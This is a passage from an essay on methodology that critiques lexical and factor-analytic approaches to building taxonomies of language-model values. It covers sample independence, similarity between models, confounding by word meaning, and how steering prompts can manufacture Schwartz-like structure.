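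A high loading is also an uncertain sign of importance. Roivainen (2022), in *Age of Acquisition of Personality Terms*, reasoned that children first learn the trait words that matter most in their lives, and compared the age at which American children learn 274 adjectives with the adjectives' loadings in the Big Five. The correlation was only −0.24. For example, children learn the word "honest" early, and "honest person" appears in books about as often as the same phrases for the hundred least used adjectives combined, but honesty has no factor of its own in the Big Five and falls between agreeableness and conscientiousness.

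The hypothesis predicts that nearly every language will have words for the most important characteristics. Joshua Wood and colleagues searched dictionaries of 13 languages from small societies that had developed in isolation from one another, looking for 100 concepts that English expresses with clusters of near-synonyms. They found nine in all 13 languages and six more in 12. The true numbers may be higher because some dictionaries were incomplete. In an earlier comparison of 12 of these languages, even words for hunger and thirst were each found in only 11. Still, most trait concepts that English speakers distinguish do not appear to be universal.

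Some of the strongest criticism now comes from inside the field. Saucier (2022) writes in *Intimations of a New Paradigm for Lexical Studies in Psychology* that the Big Five has considerable ethnocentric bias, since it came from Western samples and Germanic languages, and that it often replicates only partially or weakly. The five factors account for only about a quarter of the variance in ratings of personality words, while solutions with far more factors account for close to half and can also replicate well.

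Two of Saucier's criticisms apply to GPLA too. The elbow that Ye and colleagues relied on can seem to move when someone stretches the graph. The number of factors also depends on how many words the researcher starts with, and a list of 1,710 English adjectives supported more factors than a list of 587. The five factors in GPLA may therefore partly depend on the length of its list and the shape of one curve.

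Vocabulary also differs between groups and periods. Karl and Fischer (2026), in *Don't Pull Any Old Personality Taxonomy From the Shelf*, asked 317 students what words they would use for people who are high or low on each of the Big Five. The students gave 671 usable terms, and the overlap with 405 terms from an established list about 40 years older was only 19.75%. The researchers then scored the students' written self-descriptions with each list, and the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.28. The students had read definitions of the Big Five before they chose their words, so the study can't show whether the same five factors would emerge today. But it suggests that a trait vocabulary fits the people who use it better than it fits others. Language models learn from text by many communities over many decades, so it is hard to say whose vocabulary they have.

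### What counts as one model

In a psychology study with 500 human subjects, each subject is a different person. Biedma and colleagues drew their 525 subjects from a little over 30 models, and Ye and colleagues drew their 693 from 33.

The settings that Biedma and colleagues varied do not turn one model into several in any deep sense. At each step, a model assigns a score z to every possible next word and picks a word with a probability proportional to

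exp(z / T)

where T is the temperature. Dividing all the scores by the same number never changes their order. GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 0.5 and GPT-3.5 at 0.7 therefore agree, after any given text, about which next word is likeliest and which comes second. They differ in how often they depart from the likeliest one. Two such subjects are more like two interviews with one person than like two people.

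Steering prompts can change a model's answers much more, but Ye and colleagues gave the same 21 prompts to all 33 models. It is as if a psychologist had asked 33 people to play 21 roles each and then reported 693 respondents. Suppose, as a simplification, that each model shifts the scores by a fixed amount and each prompt does the same:

score = overall average + model effect + prompt effect

The effects are deviations from an average, so 32 of the model effects determine the 33rd, and 20 of the prompt effects determine the 21st. All 693 rows therefore vary along at most 32 + 20 = 52 dimensions, even though each row has 123 values. The other rows add information only if a prompt affects some models differently from others. This surely happens to some extent, but how much is an empirical question.

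Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem. When n answers come in groups of m, and two answers from the same group have a correlation of r, the average of all the answers is about as precise as an average of

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. For GPLA, n is 693 and m is 21. If r were 0.2, the 693 subjects would be worth about 139, and if it were 0.5 they would be worth 63. The formula is for averages, not for loadings, and it ignores the fact that the models share prompts and that several of them come from the same developer. It still gives an idea of how quickly the apparent sample shrinks.

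People usually deal with a model that a company has instructed to act as a tutor or a sales assistant, and two such products can behave differently even if they run on the same model. Saucier and Goldberg say explicitly that the lexical approach does not assume that the attributes people have words for are stable, so a model instructed in this way might count as an individual for as long as the instruction is in force.

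If so, the population is the assistants that people encounter, and a researcher should sample from those. A set of 21 prompts, most of which name a human value, is not such a sample. Contreras more cautiously treated 25 models as 25 cases, which left a small sample.

### How alike the models are

Even 33 models might not differ enough to be a good population. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted the answers into embeddings and computed the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as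 similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models gave identical answers.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will share a subject and a tone. One metaphor may compare time to a river and another to a thief, and their embeddings will still be close. When they measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after accounting for shared subject and tone. It is unknown whether people's answers would be more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few human answers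 for comparison but didn't use them, because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

The important question for the lexical hypothesis is whether answers depend on which model wrote them. Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers to each request from 25 models and found the 50 that were most alike. If every model had its own way of answering, all 50 would come from a single model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 models if the choice of model made no difference. On average, they came from about 8. So models' answers are somewhat distinctive, at least when they write mottos and metaphors, but they also overlap a great deal. No one has made the same measurement for answers about values.

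Overlap between models' values is a problem because the method detects only differences. If every developer trains its models to put honesty first, the taxonomy could leave out that priority, one of the most important facts about the models as a group.

Steering prompts are supposed to supply the missing variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tested one such prompt by telling 15 models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, then estimated how many independent directions the answers varied in. The number rose from 17.4 to 28.9 on average within each model, but only from 6.5 to 8.1 between the models' average answers. The prompt therefore made each model's answers more varied without making the models much more different from one another. The number of distinct ideas in the answers did not increase significantly. Steering for values may work differently, but variety that comes from a prompt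 is weak evidence of a varied population of models.

### Words that models took over from people

Saucier and Goldberg explain that the lexical method suits psychology but not physics or chemistry because atoms and stars do not talk to each other. If they did, scientists would want to study the concepts in their language. Language models produce language, so a defender might say that the method suits them too.

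The models in ValueLex and GPLA were answering researchers, not talking to each other. No model had to decide which of the others to rely on, so none needed a word that distinguishes reliable models from unreliable ones. If a model had coined such a word in one answer, it could not have spread to the others. The models answered in vocabulary that people had made to deal with other people.

The most direct reply is that inheriting the vocabulary from training text is enough. If a model's dispositions and its vocabulary both come from that text, the words may fit the dispositions even though no model ever needed them. There is also evidence that the vocabulary was inherited intact. Cutler and Condon (2023), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, extracted the similarities between adjectives from language models and found a structure very like the one in people's ratings of themselves and others on 435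 terms. However, the meanings of the words alone could produce this match, so it is weak evidence of how the models behave.

The reply also assumes that models differ in the ways that people do. Some differences between models have no human counterpart, such as how much text a model learned from and which examples its developer chose for post-training. Contreras's factors, which include guardedness and verbosity, suggest that such differences show up in models' self-descriptions.

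The inheritance reply also weakens the case for a separate taxonomy for machines. If models have inherited human dispositions along with human words, a taxonomy of human values should already fit them. Researchers could use Schwartz's ten values, or the factors from the German and Estonian studies, and would have little need to build a new one.

### People as the speakers

Perhaps the relevant speakers are the people who use machines, who do have a stake in how machines behave. Someone who relies on an assistant for medical information needs to know whether it makes things up, and will want to warn others if it does.

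Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues (2020), in *Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents Using the Psycholexical Approach*, came closest to testing this in the study of voice assistants mentioned earlier. In their online survey, 135 people described an assistant they had used. In the laboratory, 30 people carried out seven tasks with each of Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant and then described all three. The researchers also searched 30,000 online reviews. Only 28 adjectives turned up in all three sources, while 493 turned up in just one, so any single source would have missed most of the vocabulary. The researchers added Goldberg's 339 adjectives for people before pruning the list, and each of the 744 raters judged one assistant. The ten factors accounted for 49% of the variance:

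| Factor | Examples of adjectives |
|---|---|
| Confrontational | abusive, negligent, deceitful |
| Dysfunctional | reckless, lazy, inoperable |
| Serviceable | informative, functional, accurate |
| Unstable | nervous, rude, temperamental |
| Approachable | peaceful, easy-going, respectful |
| Social-Entertaining | humorous, playful, funny |
| Social-Inclined | agreeable, willing, friendly |
| Social-Assisting | pragmatic, diplomatic, vigilant |
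| Self-Conscious | assertive, competitive, creative |
| Artificial | synthetic, robotic, intrusive |

This design is closer to the original idea than either machine value study. The raters had interacted with the machines, and some of the words, such as "laggy" in the reviews, plainly come from those interactions. The design also relies on descriptions by others, whereas Biedma and colleagues asked only for self-descriptions. Saucier sees no particular reason to prefer self-ratings to descriptions by others, and remarks that gossip seems more universal than telling people about one's self-concept.

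One of the factors, Serviceable, gives ValueLex some independent support. It includes "accurate", "knowledgeable", "informative" and "helpful", which all have close equivalents among the words Biedma and colleagues list under Competence. People who describe assistants and models that describe themselves both seem to group these qualities together. The grouping could still come from the meanings of the words, since people would probably group them the same way when describing a librarian.

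The weak point is that 744 raters rated only three voice assistants. Most of the differences in the ratings must have come from differences between raters, including how much they liked their assistant and how they used the scale. The factors therefore describe how people's impressions of voice assistants vary. To find out how the assistants themselves vary, a researcher would need many assistants, and raters who knew several well enough to compare them.

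The study was also about personality rather than values. Users can notice that an assistant is abrupt, but as with people, they can only infer what it considers important. Still, a larger study of this kind would meet the conditions better than text from models does. It would show the dimensions on which people distinguish machines, which may be what a buyer or regulator most needs to know.

### Conventions among models

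A bolder reply is that models could become a language community of their own. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied groups of 24 copies of the same model. In each interaction, the program paired two copies at random, and each chose a "name" from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they did not. Each copy had a record of its last five interactions but was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

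The groups nevertheless settled on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds, even in groups of up to 200. Which letter won was not purely a matter of chance. When the only options were Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 initially chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third interaction they chose it 56.3% of the time, because they responded differently to the same history when the letters were swapped. The group then tended to converge on M. Testing a single copy at the start would not have revealed this preference.

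Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the conventions were spontaneous. Research on coordination games is probably in the models' training text, so the models may have recognised the game and known how to play it. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and most could identify a coordination game and say that the best move after a success is to repeat it. Ashery and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that recognising a game does not prove that a model uses that knowledge when it plays, and that the collective preferences differ from model to model.

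The objection could plausibly explain why the groups converge, but it is less convincing about which letter they converge on, since no textbook on coordination games gives a reason to prefer M to Q.

The experiment by Ashery and colleagues shows that copies of a model can agree on a label, which is much less than the lexical hypothesis requires. The labels were letters that did not refer to anything. All members of a group were copies of one model, so they had no lasting differences to talk about, and their only reason to agree was a reward the researchers had written into the prompt. Ashery and colleagues leave groups that mix different models, and conventions about anything more meaningful than letters, to future work.

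A relevant experiment would put models of varying reliability in one group and let them choose their partners and exchange messages about each other. If they began using a particular word for partners who break agreements, and later members picked it up, the process described by the lexical hypothesis would be occurring among machines. But the resulting vocabulary would belong to that group, so it would not justify treating the English words in ValueLex or GPLA as the product of such a process.

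### Words that may not exist yet

All three replies accept that words for the important differences exist or could arise naturally. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will have to invent some of these words. They start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, so even a familiar word may not fit. If researchers find a part of a network that responds to positive and negative reviews and name it after "sentiment", they are more likely to assume that the machine's concept is the same as theirs.

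Board games show that a machine can have a useful concept that human experts lack, and that people can sometimes learn it. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that surprised experts, and people still have no name for the general idea behind it, if there was one. Researchers later extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters.

It is less clear that human and machine concepts differ in this way when it comes to the values of language models. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, whereas language models learn mostly from human writing, so their concepts are probably closer to ours. Hewitt and colleagues assume the difference exists and do not try to measure it for values.

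They also consider the objection that existing words are enough because people can combine them into longer descriptions. They concede this may be possible, but reply that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to build on. Without a word for "house", we could describe one each time, but we would struggle to talk about houseboats.

The machine taxonomies rest on two versions of the lexical hypothesis. A machine value that takes a paragraph to explain would be a counterexample to the single-word version used by Biedma and colleagues. The version used by Ye and colleagues could still hold, since a paragraph is also language. However, their procedure might miss the value because it gives each value a short name.

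Pruning the word list makes this kind of omission more likely. Völkel and colleagues removed slang from theirs, as psychologists usually do. This does little harm when the list describes human traits, because most languages have had centuries to develop standard words for them. But people have been describing conversational machines for only a few years, and their newest words for them will often be slang.

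Hewitt and colleagues have tried adding words without waiting for people to coin them. They give a model an embedding for a new word and train only that embedding on examples of preferred answers. Two of their words stand for human ideas about the length and variety of answers, and putting them in a prompt changes the answers accordingly. Another stands for the model's own notion of a good answer, and they use it to examine which answers the model favours. A researcher could define value words in the same way, from what a model prefers, and then look for English equivalents.

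## The charge that the method is circular

Suppose a researcher collects value words from language models, finds that honesty and fairness go together, and reports a dimension of machine values. A sceptic may object that the dimension existed before anyone consulted a model. The sceptic may mean that the words come from people, that the meanings of the words produce the dimensions, or that the researchers' own prompts and scoring tools introduce the structure. Answering one of these objections often leaves the others unanswered, and ValueLex and GPLA are not equally vulnerable to them.

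### Human words in, human words out

A language model learns its vocabulary from text that people wrote, so it is no surprise when it answers a question about its values with "fairness" and "justice". On this view, a taxonomy of such answers is a list of human values reproduced by a machine.

But people don't invent their vocabulary either. Children learn the word "generous" from adults, and we can still learn something about children by comparing how generous they are. A shared vocabulary doesn't determine how its users differ. In the earlier example with four value words, honesty went with fairness and adventure with boldness. If some models told users unwelcome truths and suggested daring plans, while others were even-handed and curious about anything new, honesty would go with boldness and fairness with adventure. The vocabulary is the same in both cases, so a researcher has to measure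 the models to find out which one holds.

Inherited words are therefore a smaller problem for GPLA than for ValueLex. GPLA has a score for every model subject on every value, whereas Biedma and colleagues' ValueLex has only lists of words. One would expect a system that learned from human text to list mostly familiar human values.

Inheritance does affect which factors come out large. Trofimova (2014), in *Observer Bias*, points out that everyday language has more words for social behaviour than for physical behaviour, and more for negative emotions than for positive ones. She argues that the largest factors in lexical studies of personality reflect these proportions. The arithmetic supports her. Suppose we add "justice" to the four words, and it correlates at 0.8 with honesty and fairness and at 0 with the other two. The eigenvalue of the honesty component rises from 1.8 to

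1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6

while the one for adventure and boldness stays at 1.8. The models have not changed, but one of their dimensions now looks more important.

In GPLA, Social Responsibility has 43 values and Rationality has four. This may be partly because people have coined so many words for treating each other well. Ye and colleagues removed near-duplicates, which should have reduced the problem, but they kept both "equity" and "equality", and both "timeliness" and "punctuality". The taxonomy is probably a better guide to which values go together than to which group of values matters most.

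### Dimensions from the meanings of words

A more serious complaint is that the researcher may be measuring English. *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?* (Leising, Borgstede and colleagues, 2025) opens with a 1965 warning from the anthropologist Roy D'Andrade that scientists easily "confuse propositions about the world with propositions about language".

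The four words show how this can happen. We can replace each correlation with the cosine similarity between the two words' embeddings. If honesty and fairness have a similarity of 0.8, adventure and boldness do too, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0, then the numbers are the same as before. So are the results: two components with eigenvalues of 1.8, and loadings of 0.95 after rotation. But this time nobody has rated anything, and there are no subjects whose values could differ. The components alone would not show whether they came from several hundred people's ratings or from word embeddings.

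Leising and colleagues explain why the correlations themselves do not settle the question. Judgements that a person is "punctual" and "reliable" may go together because both words refer partly to the same thing, such as how promptly the person turns up. If promptness has a weight of 0.9 in judgements of punctuality and 0.6 in judgements of reliability, and nothing else connects them, the two will correlate at

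0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54

Now suppose instead that each word refers to a separate habit, with a weight of 0.9, and that the same upbringing shapes both habits, with a weight of 0.82. The correlation is

0.9 × 0.82 × 0.82 × 0.9 = 0.54

The shared upbringing would be a discovery about people, whereas the overlap in meaning is something that any competent speaker knew already.

### The same dispute about people

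Psychologists have argued about this since the 1960s. In 1966, Passini and Norman had university students rate classmates after less than 15 minutes in the same room, with no chance to talk. The ratings produced much the same five factors as ratings by people who knew each other well. The students could see how a stranger dressed and sat, but they can hardly have known whether he was conscientious. They seem to have relied on a general idea of which traits go together.

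Richard Shweder and D'Andrade turned this suspicion into the systematic distortion hypothesis, which holds that people who rate others from memory fill gaps by relying on how similar the words are in meaning. Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, summarise Shweder and D'Andrade's evidence from seven studies. Observers recorded what people did as it happened and later rated the same people from memory, and judges estimated how similar the categories of behaviour were in meaning. Each source gave a table of how the categories were related. The tables from memory correlated with the tables of meanings at 0.75 on average, but the tables of recorded behaviour correlated at only 0.26 with the meanings and 0.25 with the memory ratings. Shweder and D'Andrade accepted that people differ in stable ways but doubted that the differences are organised as our trait words suggest.

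Jack Block and two colleagues objected that counts of behaviour capture complex psychological concepts poorly, and Romer and Revelle then identified a specific fault in the counting. Observers usually ticked one category for each act. Suppose eight categories form a circle, from dominant through cold and submissive to warm and extraverted, and an observer sees each of them once. A tick for one category means no tick for the other seven, so any two categories correlate at −1/7, or about −0.14, even neighbours such as dominant and extraverted. If the observer instead scores each of the same acts on all eight categories, from 2 for the best description down to −2 for its opposite, neighbours correlate at 0.67.

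In Romer and Revelle's own experiment, immediate ratings on all categories produced a table that correlated at 0.91 with the one from memory, compared with 0.45 when observers ticked a single category. Similarity in meaning correlated at 0.71 with the immediate ratings. If meaning affected memory only through those ratings, it should correlate with memory at 0.71 × 0.91, or 0.65. The observed correlation was 0.63, so memory seems to have added almost no distortion.

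This result rules out memory as the explanation, but not language, because the meanings of the words had already shaped the immediate ratings. Romer and Revelle consider that proper, because an observer who calls an act dominant has also said that it is not submissive. However, their observers worked from descriptions of behaviour rather than the behaviour itself, so the acts had already been put into words. The same is usually true in studies of machine values, because their data are text.

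The kind of word may matter too. In *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, Semin and Greenslade distinguish verbs for particular behaviours from trait adjectives and argue that similarity of meaning does not affect ratings that use the verbs. If they are right, ratings that use value words are likely to be affected, because "fairness" is at least as far from any particular act as "fair" is.

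The dispute later moved to questionnaires. Arnulf and colleagues' semantic theory of survey response holds that the meanings of the questions largely determine how the answers correlate. Yanitski and Westbury (2026) review the evidence in *semanticfa*. Similarity of meaning explained 47% to 79% of the variance in the correlations in three samples of answers to workplace surveys, but almost none for a five-factor personality inventory. Arnulf's team suggested that such inventories ask about a wide range of past behaviour, so the answers contain information that the wording does not supply. Newer embeddings have since recovered structure from the wording of similar inventories, so the weak result was probably due in part to the older tools.

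Trofimova draws the harshest conclusion, that the lexical approach describes only words unless correlations between words match correlations between the systems that produce behaviour. She also doubts that raters judge words neutrally. In her two studies, people with more physical or social endurance rated various general concepts more positively. She is criticising the claim that lexical factors reveal the biology of temperament, and neither team makes that claim about machines. But Ye and colleagues write of the "intrinsic values" of language models, which is also a claim about whatever produces the words.

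### Structure without respondents

Embeddings can be used to test how well word meaning alone reproduces the factors found in people's ratings. In *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, Cutler and Condon placed each adjective in a sentence about how friends describe the speaker's personality, left two other words blank, and compared the adjectives using a language model's internal representation of the blanks. The first three factors had congruence coefficients of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79 with the factors from people's ratings. The resemblance is clear but well short of the 0.95 needed for equivalence. Neuroticism and openness appeared only weakly and inconsistently.

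Cutler and Condon do not regard this as a problem for the lexical hypothesis, because they take its essence to be that meaning and behaviour have the same structure. This is the best reply to the charge when the subjects are people. If people who break promises also tend to arrive late, speakers will often have reason to mention both faults together, and the words for them will become closer in meaning. The strangers in Passini and Norman's experiment might then have been using a rough summary of what generations of speakers had observed.

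The reply is much weaker for language models. Speakers settled the meanings of "honesty" and "boldness" long before such models existed, so those meanings cannot be based on which qualities go together in models. The meanings could match how qualities group in models only if models had inherited human patterns of behaviour along with human words. Models that learned from similar text will also associate words in similar ways, even if they differ in other respects.

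Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of test from traits to values in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*. They computed an embedding for each of the 57 statements in a questionnaire developed by Schwartz and others, which uses three statements to measure each of 19 values. Raw embeddings almost never have negative similarities, because all sentences share many features of ordinary language. Pellert and colleagues therefore subtracted the average of all 57 embeddings from each one, a method they call SQuID.

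With the best of their five embedding models, the similarities between pairs of values correlated at 0.74 with those in data from people in 49 countries, so the wording explains 55% of the variance. The statements for each value were slightly more consistent with one another in the embeddings than in people's answers, with an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.77 against 0.70. Random numbers gave −0.05. When the researchers drew a map with similar values close together, it was roughly circular and had congruence coefficients of 0.88 and 0.82 with the human map, though stimulation was visibly much closer to hedonism than it is in people.

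The subtraction matters because opposition between values is central to Schwartz's theory. Suppose the four embeddings have length 1, with similarities of 0.8 within each pair and 0.3 between honesty or fairness and adventure or boldness. Subtracting the average embedding changes the 0.8s to 0.5 and the 0.3s to −0.75, so honesty and adventure go from mildly alike to strongly opposed. Some negative similarities are unavoidable, since embeddings that add up to zero cannot all point the same way. Some of the opposition in any such circle therefore comes from the arithmetic, though the data determine which values end up opposite each other. This problem is not specific to SQuID, since psychologists who study values do the equivalent when they subtract each person's average rating from that person's answers.

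Pellert and colleagues concede that the embedding models' training data may have included the questionnaire and the theory. They doubt that this matters much, partly because they never told the models what they were trying to reconstruct. But the models would not need that information if their training text contained many discussions of Schwartz's theory, because neighbouring values would then have appeared in similar contexts. Psychologists also wrote the statements to express the theory, so 55% may be more than one would get from value words that nobody had selected for that purpose.

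In October 2026, Yanitski and Westbury released software for factor analysis without respondents and compared its results for 50 Big Five statements with the answers of 874,434 people. The congruence between each factor and its closest human counterpart ranged from 0.92 for openness to 0.52 for agreeableness. Openness was one of the factors Cutler and Condon had trouble recovering, so which factors can be recovered from meaning evidently depends on the wording and the embedding model. Pairs of statements with more similar meanings also tended to have more similar answers, but the correlation was only 0.46.

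The failures are the most useful part of this research. Yanitski and Westbury describe a study of 145 psychiatric symptoms in which insomnia and physical complaints formed one factor in people's responses but not in the wording. People with insomnia often have physical complaints too, perhaps for physiological reasons, but the descriptions have little in common, so no analysis of the words would have revealed the link. In another study, of a character-strengths questionnaire, every factor model that fitted the wording also fitted the answers of 31,697 people, but so did about half of the models that did not fit the wording. People's answers can therefore have a structure that the language only partly shows.

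### How this applies to the machine taxonomies

The charge applies directly to ValueLex, where the step that sorts words by their embeddings is openly a grouping by meaning.

In GPLA, word meanings affect the scores less visibly, through a language model called ValueLlama that judges whether the statements in each answer support or oppose each value. ValueLlama will treat "timeliness" and "punctuality" almost alike in any text, so their scores will rise and fall together whichever model wrote the answer. Both belong to Rule-Following, along with "law-abiding behavior", "legality" and a value also called "rule-following". Part of the high internal consistency that Ye and colleagues report must come from such near-synonyms.

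Leising and colleagues also discuss the halo effect, in which a judge who likes someone credits that person with many good qualities. ValueLlama scores every subject, so GPLA has no mixture of strict and lenient judges. But if ValueLlama tends to find several admirable values in any warm and thoughtful answer, equity, empathy and teamwork will correlate for that reason. These three have the highest loadings in the taxonomy, between 0.87 and 0.89. Ye and colleagues report that ValueLlama agrees with psychologists on about 90% of individual judgements, but this figure does not show whether its errors are correlated across values.

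Ye and colleagues could estimate the size of the problem without new measurements by computing embeddings for the 92 values in their final taxonomy and checking how much of the variance in the correlations the embedding similarities explain. If they explained nearly all of it, the 693 subjects would have contributed almost nothing. If they explained much less, the models, the prompts or the scoring must have added something. Even then, correlations that match the wording would remain ambiguous, because a real tendency of models can also match the meaning of the words. A researcher would need evidence of what the models do to tell whether such a correlation reflects a real tendency or only the wording.

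### Steering by Schwartz's list

No one seems to have published the objection that the instrument supplies the structure, but it follows from the 21 steering prompts that Ye and colleagues list in an appendix. Nineteen of them name a value from the refined version of Schwartz's theory, which divides his ten values more finely and adds humility and "face", the protection of one's public image. The other two are a plain instruction to be a helpful assistant and a prompt about animal welfare. So 627 of the 693 subjects got their assigned values from the human theory that GPLA was supposed to improve on.

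A simple case shows what steering can do to a correlation. Suppose that boldness and order are unrelated in a large group of subjects and that both scores have a standard deviation of 1. We tell half of the subjects to be bold, which raises their boldness by 1 and lowers their order by 1, and we steer the other half the opposite way. Within each half, the two values are still unrelated. In the combined data, the covariance is −1. The variance of each score is 2, of which 1 was there before and 1 comes from the steering. The correlation is therefore

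−1 / 2 = −0.5

If we steered twice as hard, the correlation would be −0.8. A researcher who looked only at the combined data would conclude that models that score high on boldness tend to score low on order.

The prompts come from Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, who were trying to get models to imitate a population of people. They gave six models the same 57-statement questionnaire that Pellert and colleagues used, 300 times with each of five kinds of prompt and at two temperatures. They then measured how far the resulting map of the 19 values was from the human map, where 0 would be a perfect match:

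| What the prompt added | Distance from the human map |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| a title and surname | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| an age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| a short character sketch by the model | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| one of Schwartz's values | 0.10 to 0.23 |

When nothing was added to the prompt, the models' answers varied little from one run to the next and did not resemble the human structure. GPT-4, for example, ranked obedience to rules first, while people rank it sixteenth of 19 values. When the prompt named a single value, every model's answers came close to Schwartz's circle.

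Rozen and colleagues also found out how this happens. The value in the prompt received the highest score, its neighbours on the circle scored nearly as high, and scores fell with distance. In five of the six models, the pattern followed a sine wave around the circle. That is sufficient to create the circular structure by itself. Suppose a prompt changes a value at an angle a from the steered one by d × cos(a), and a researcher uses prompts spaced evenly around the circle. If the subjects also have unrelated differences with a variance of 1, two values separated by an angle b will correlate at

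(d² / 2) × cos(b) / (1 + d² / 2)

In a circle of values, neighbours correlate positively, values a quarter of the circle apart do not correlate, and opposites correlate negatively. Ye and colleagues report that their five factors fit a circle, with Risk-Taking opposite Rule-Following, but this fit may be an effect of their prompts.

Rozen and colleagues stress that each prompt mentions only one value and that the models infer the other 18, so the models do contribute something. But a model can learn how human values relate to one another without having those values. Ye and colleagues changed the wording so that the model answers as "an AI assistant that desires" the value rather than as a person who has it. This may make the model imitate people less, but they did not test whether it does.

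Some evidence also counts against the strongest form of the charge. In Gemma 2 27B, at the higher temperature, prompts with an age, job and hobby matched the human circle slightly better than prompts that named a value (0.15 against 0.17, where lower is better). GPT-4 did equally well at that temperature with character sketches it had written itself. So Schwartz's structure can appear without steering by his list, although all of these prompts still asked the models to play human beings.

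### GPLA's agreement with Schwartz's values

In a human study, strong correlations with Schwartz's values, such as the −0.78 between Risk-Taking and security, would count in favour of a new taxonomy because they show agreement with an established measure. In GPLA, some agreement was inevitable because several prompts instructed models to desire safety, obedience or tradition and others instructed them to desire excitement or independence, which is the contrast that Risk-Taking describes.

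The measures also overlap. The 24 values that make up Risk-Taking include stimulation, conformity (with a loading of −0.67) and tradition (−0.45). "Safety" and "stability", which also load negatively, are close to what Schwartz means by security. The negative correlation between Risk-Taking and Schwartz's conformity is therefore partly a correlation of conformity with itself. The same applies to the link between Self-Competence and Schwartz's achievement, since achievement is one of the six values in that factor.

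Language models also performed almost every other step. Kaleido, the model that named most of the values, came out of a project about human values, rights and duties, so it was likely to describe even an unusual tendency with a familiar label. If a chatbot regularly warned users not to rely on its memory, Kaleido might call that "honesty" or "safety", and the more specific tendency would be lost before the analysis began.

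Ye and colleagues defend steering because it covers the whole range of values and because companies commonly steer models towards roles in public products. A correlation does need variation, and 33 models with the same default instruction might not have supplied much. But the steering is less realistic than they suggest, since few companies deploy an assistant steered to desire "taking advantage of every opportunity to enjoy life's pleasures".

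The better defence is that Rationality emerged as a separate factor even though no prompt called for objectivity or logic. This is some evidence that GPLA can find dimensions that nobody put in, though ValueLlama may have grouped the four values in this factor because their meanings are close.

Ye and colleagues could partly answer this question with their existing data. They have scores for 33 models under each prompt, so they could compute the correlations separately for each of the 21 groups and average them. In the example of boldness and order, this would give 0 instead of −0.5. If Risk-Taking and Rule-Following were still opposed within the groups, the opposition could not come only from giving different subjects different instructions.

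### Human theory as the yardstick for ValueLex

The role of Schwartz's theory is clearest where Ye and colleagues criticise ValueLex. In one of two tests, they used embeddings to search the ValueLex word list for a counterpart to each of Schwartz's ten values, and found none for achievement, self-direction or hedonism. They take this as a sign that direct questions miss some of the values models hold.

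That is possible, but a model that doesn't mention pleasure may simply not value it. Biedma and colleagues were looking for values specific to language models, and the absence of hedonism from such a list could be one of the more believable results. The test also depends on its cut-off, a similarity of at least 0.53 for a word to count as a match. Many readers would consider "freedom", a word in the ValueLex taxonomy, close to self-direction, which Schwartz defines as independent thought and action.

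The other test concerns using co-occurrence in place of correlations. Ye and colleagues matched each ValueLex word to the most similar of Schwartz's values and calculated how often words for different values appeared in the same answers. Apart from power and achievement, the pattern generally contradicted his circle. They conclude that two values can appear in the same answer without being related.

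They are probably right about co-occurrence, but there is a better reason than the mismatch with Schwartz. Someone listing the words that best represent their values will usually avoid repetition, so they may leave out "truthfulness" if they have already listed "honesty". Romer and Revelle's observers could tick only one category for each act, which similarly made similar categories look unrelated or even opposed. This defect in ValueLex does not depend on any theory of human values.

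The mismatch is ambiguous evidence. It could mean that co-occurrence is a bad measure, or that the values of language models do not form Schwartz's circle. Biedma and colleagues would welcome the second explanation, since they claim that their dimensions do not inherently conflict. Ye and colleagues can't rule it out by appealing to a theory about people. They are also inconsistent, because they treat Rationality's failure to match any of Schwartz's values as a difference between machines and humans, but treat ValueLex's failure to match his circle as an error. A fair test would compare how well the two taxonomies predict something that neither team used to build them.

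### A design that would escape the charges

A better study would start with models from many developers, under the instructions they have in real products, and would not tell any of them what to value. If the models were too similar to analyse, the researcher could add other instructions but would compute correlations separately for each one, so that differences between the instructions could not create a dimension.

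The study would record acts instead of value words. For example, a program can check whether a model runs a test before declaring its code finished, asks before deleting a file, reports its own mistake, or abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The researcher would sample these acts from the work models actually do and name the factors only at the end. Kindness could then no longer look like the largest dimension just because people have many words for it, although the researcher would need to choose tasks as carefully as lexical researchers choose words.

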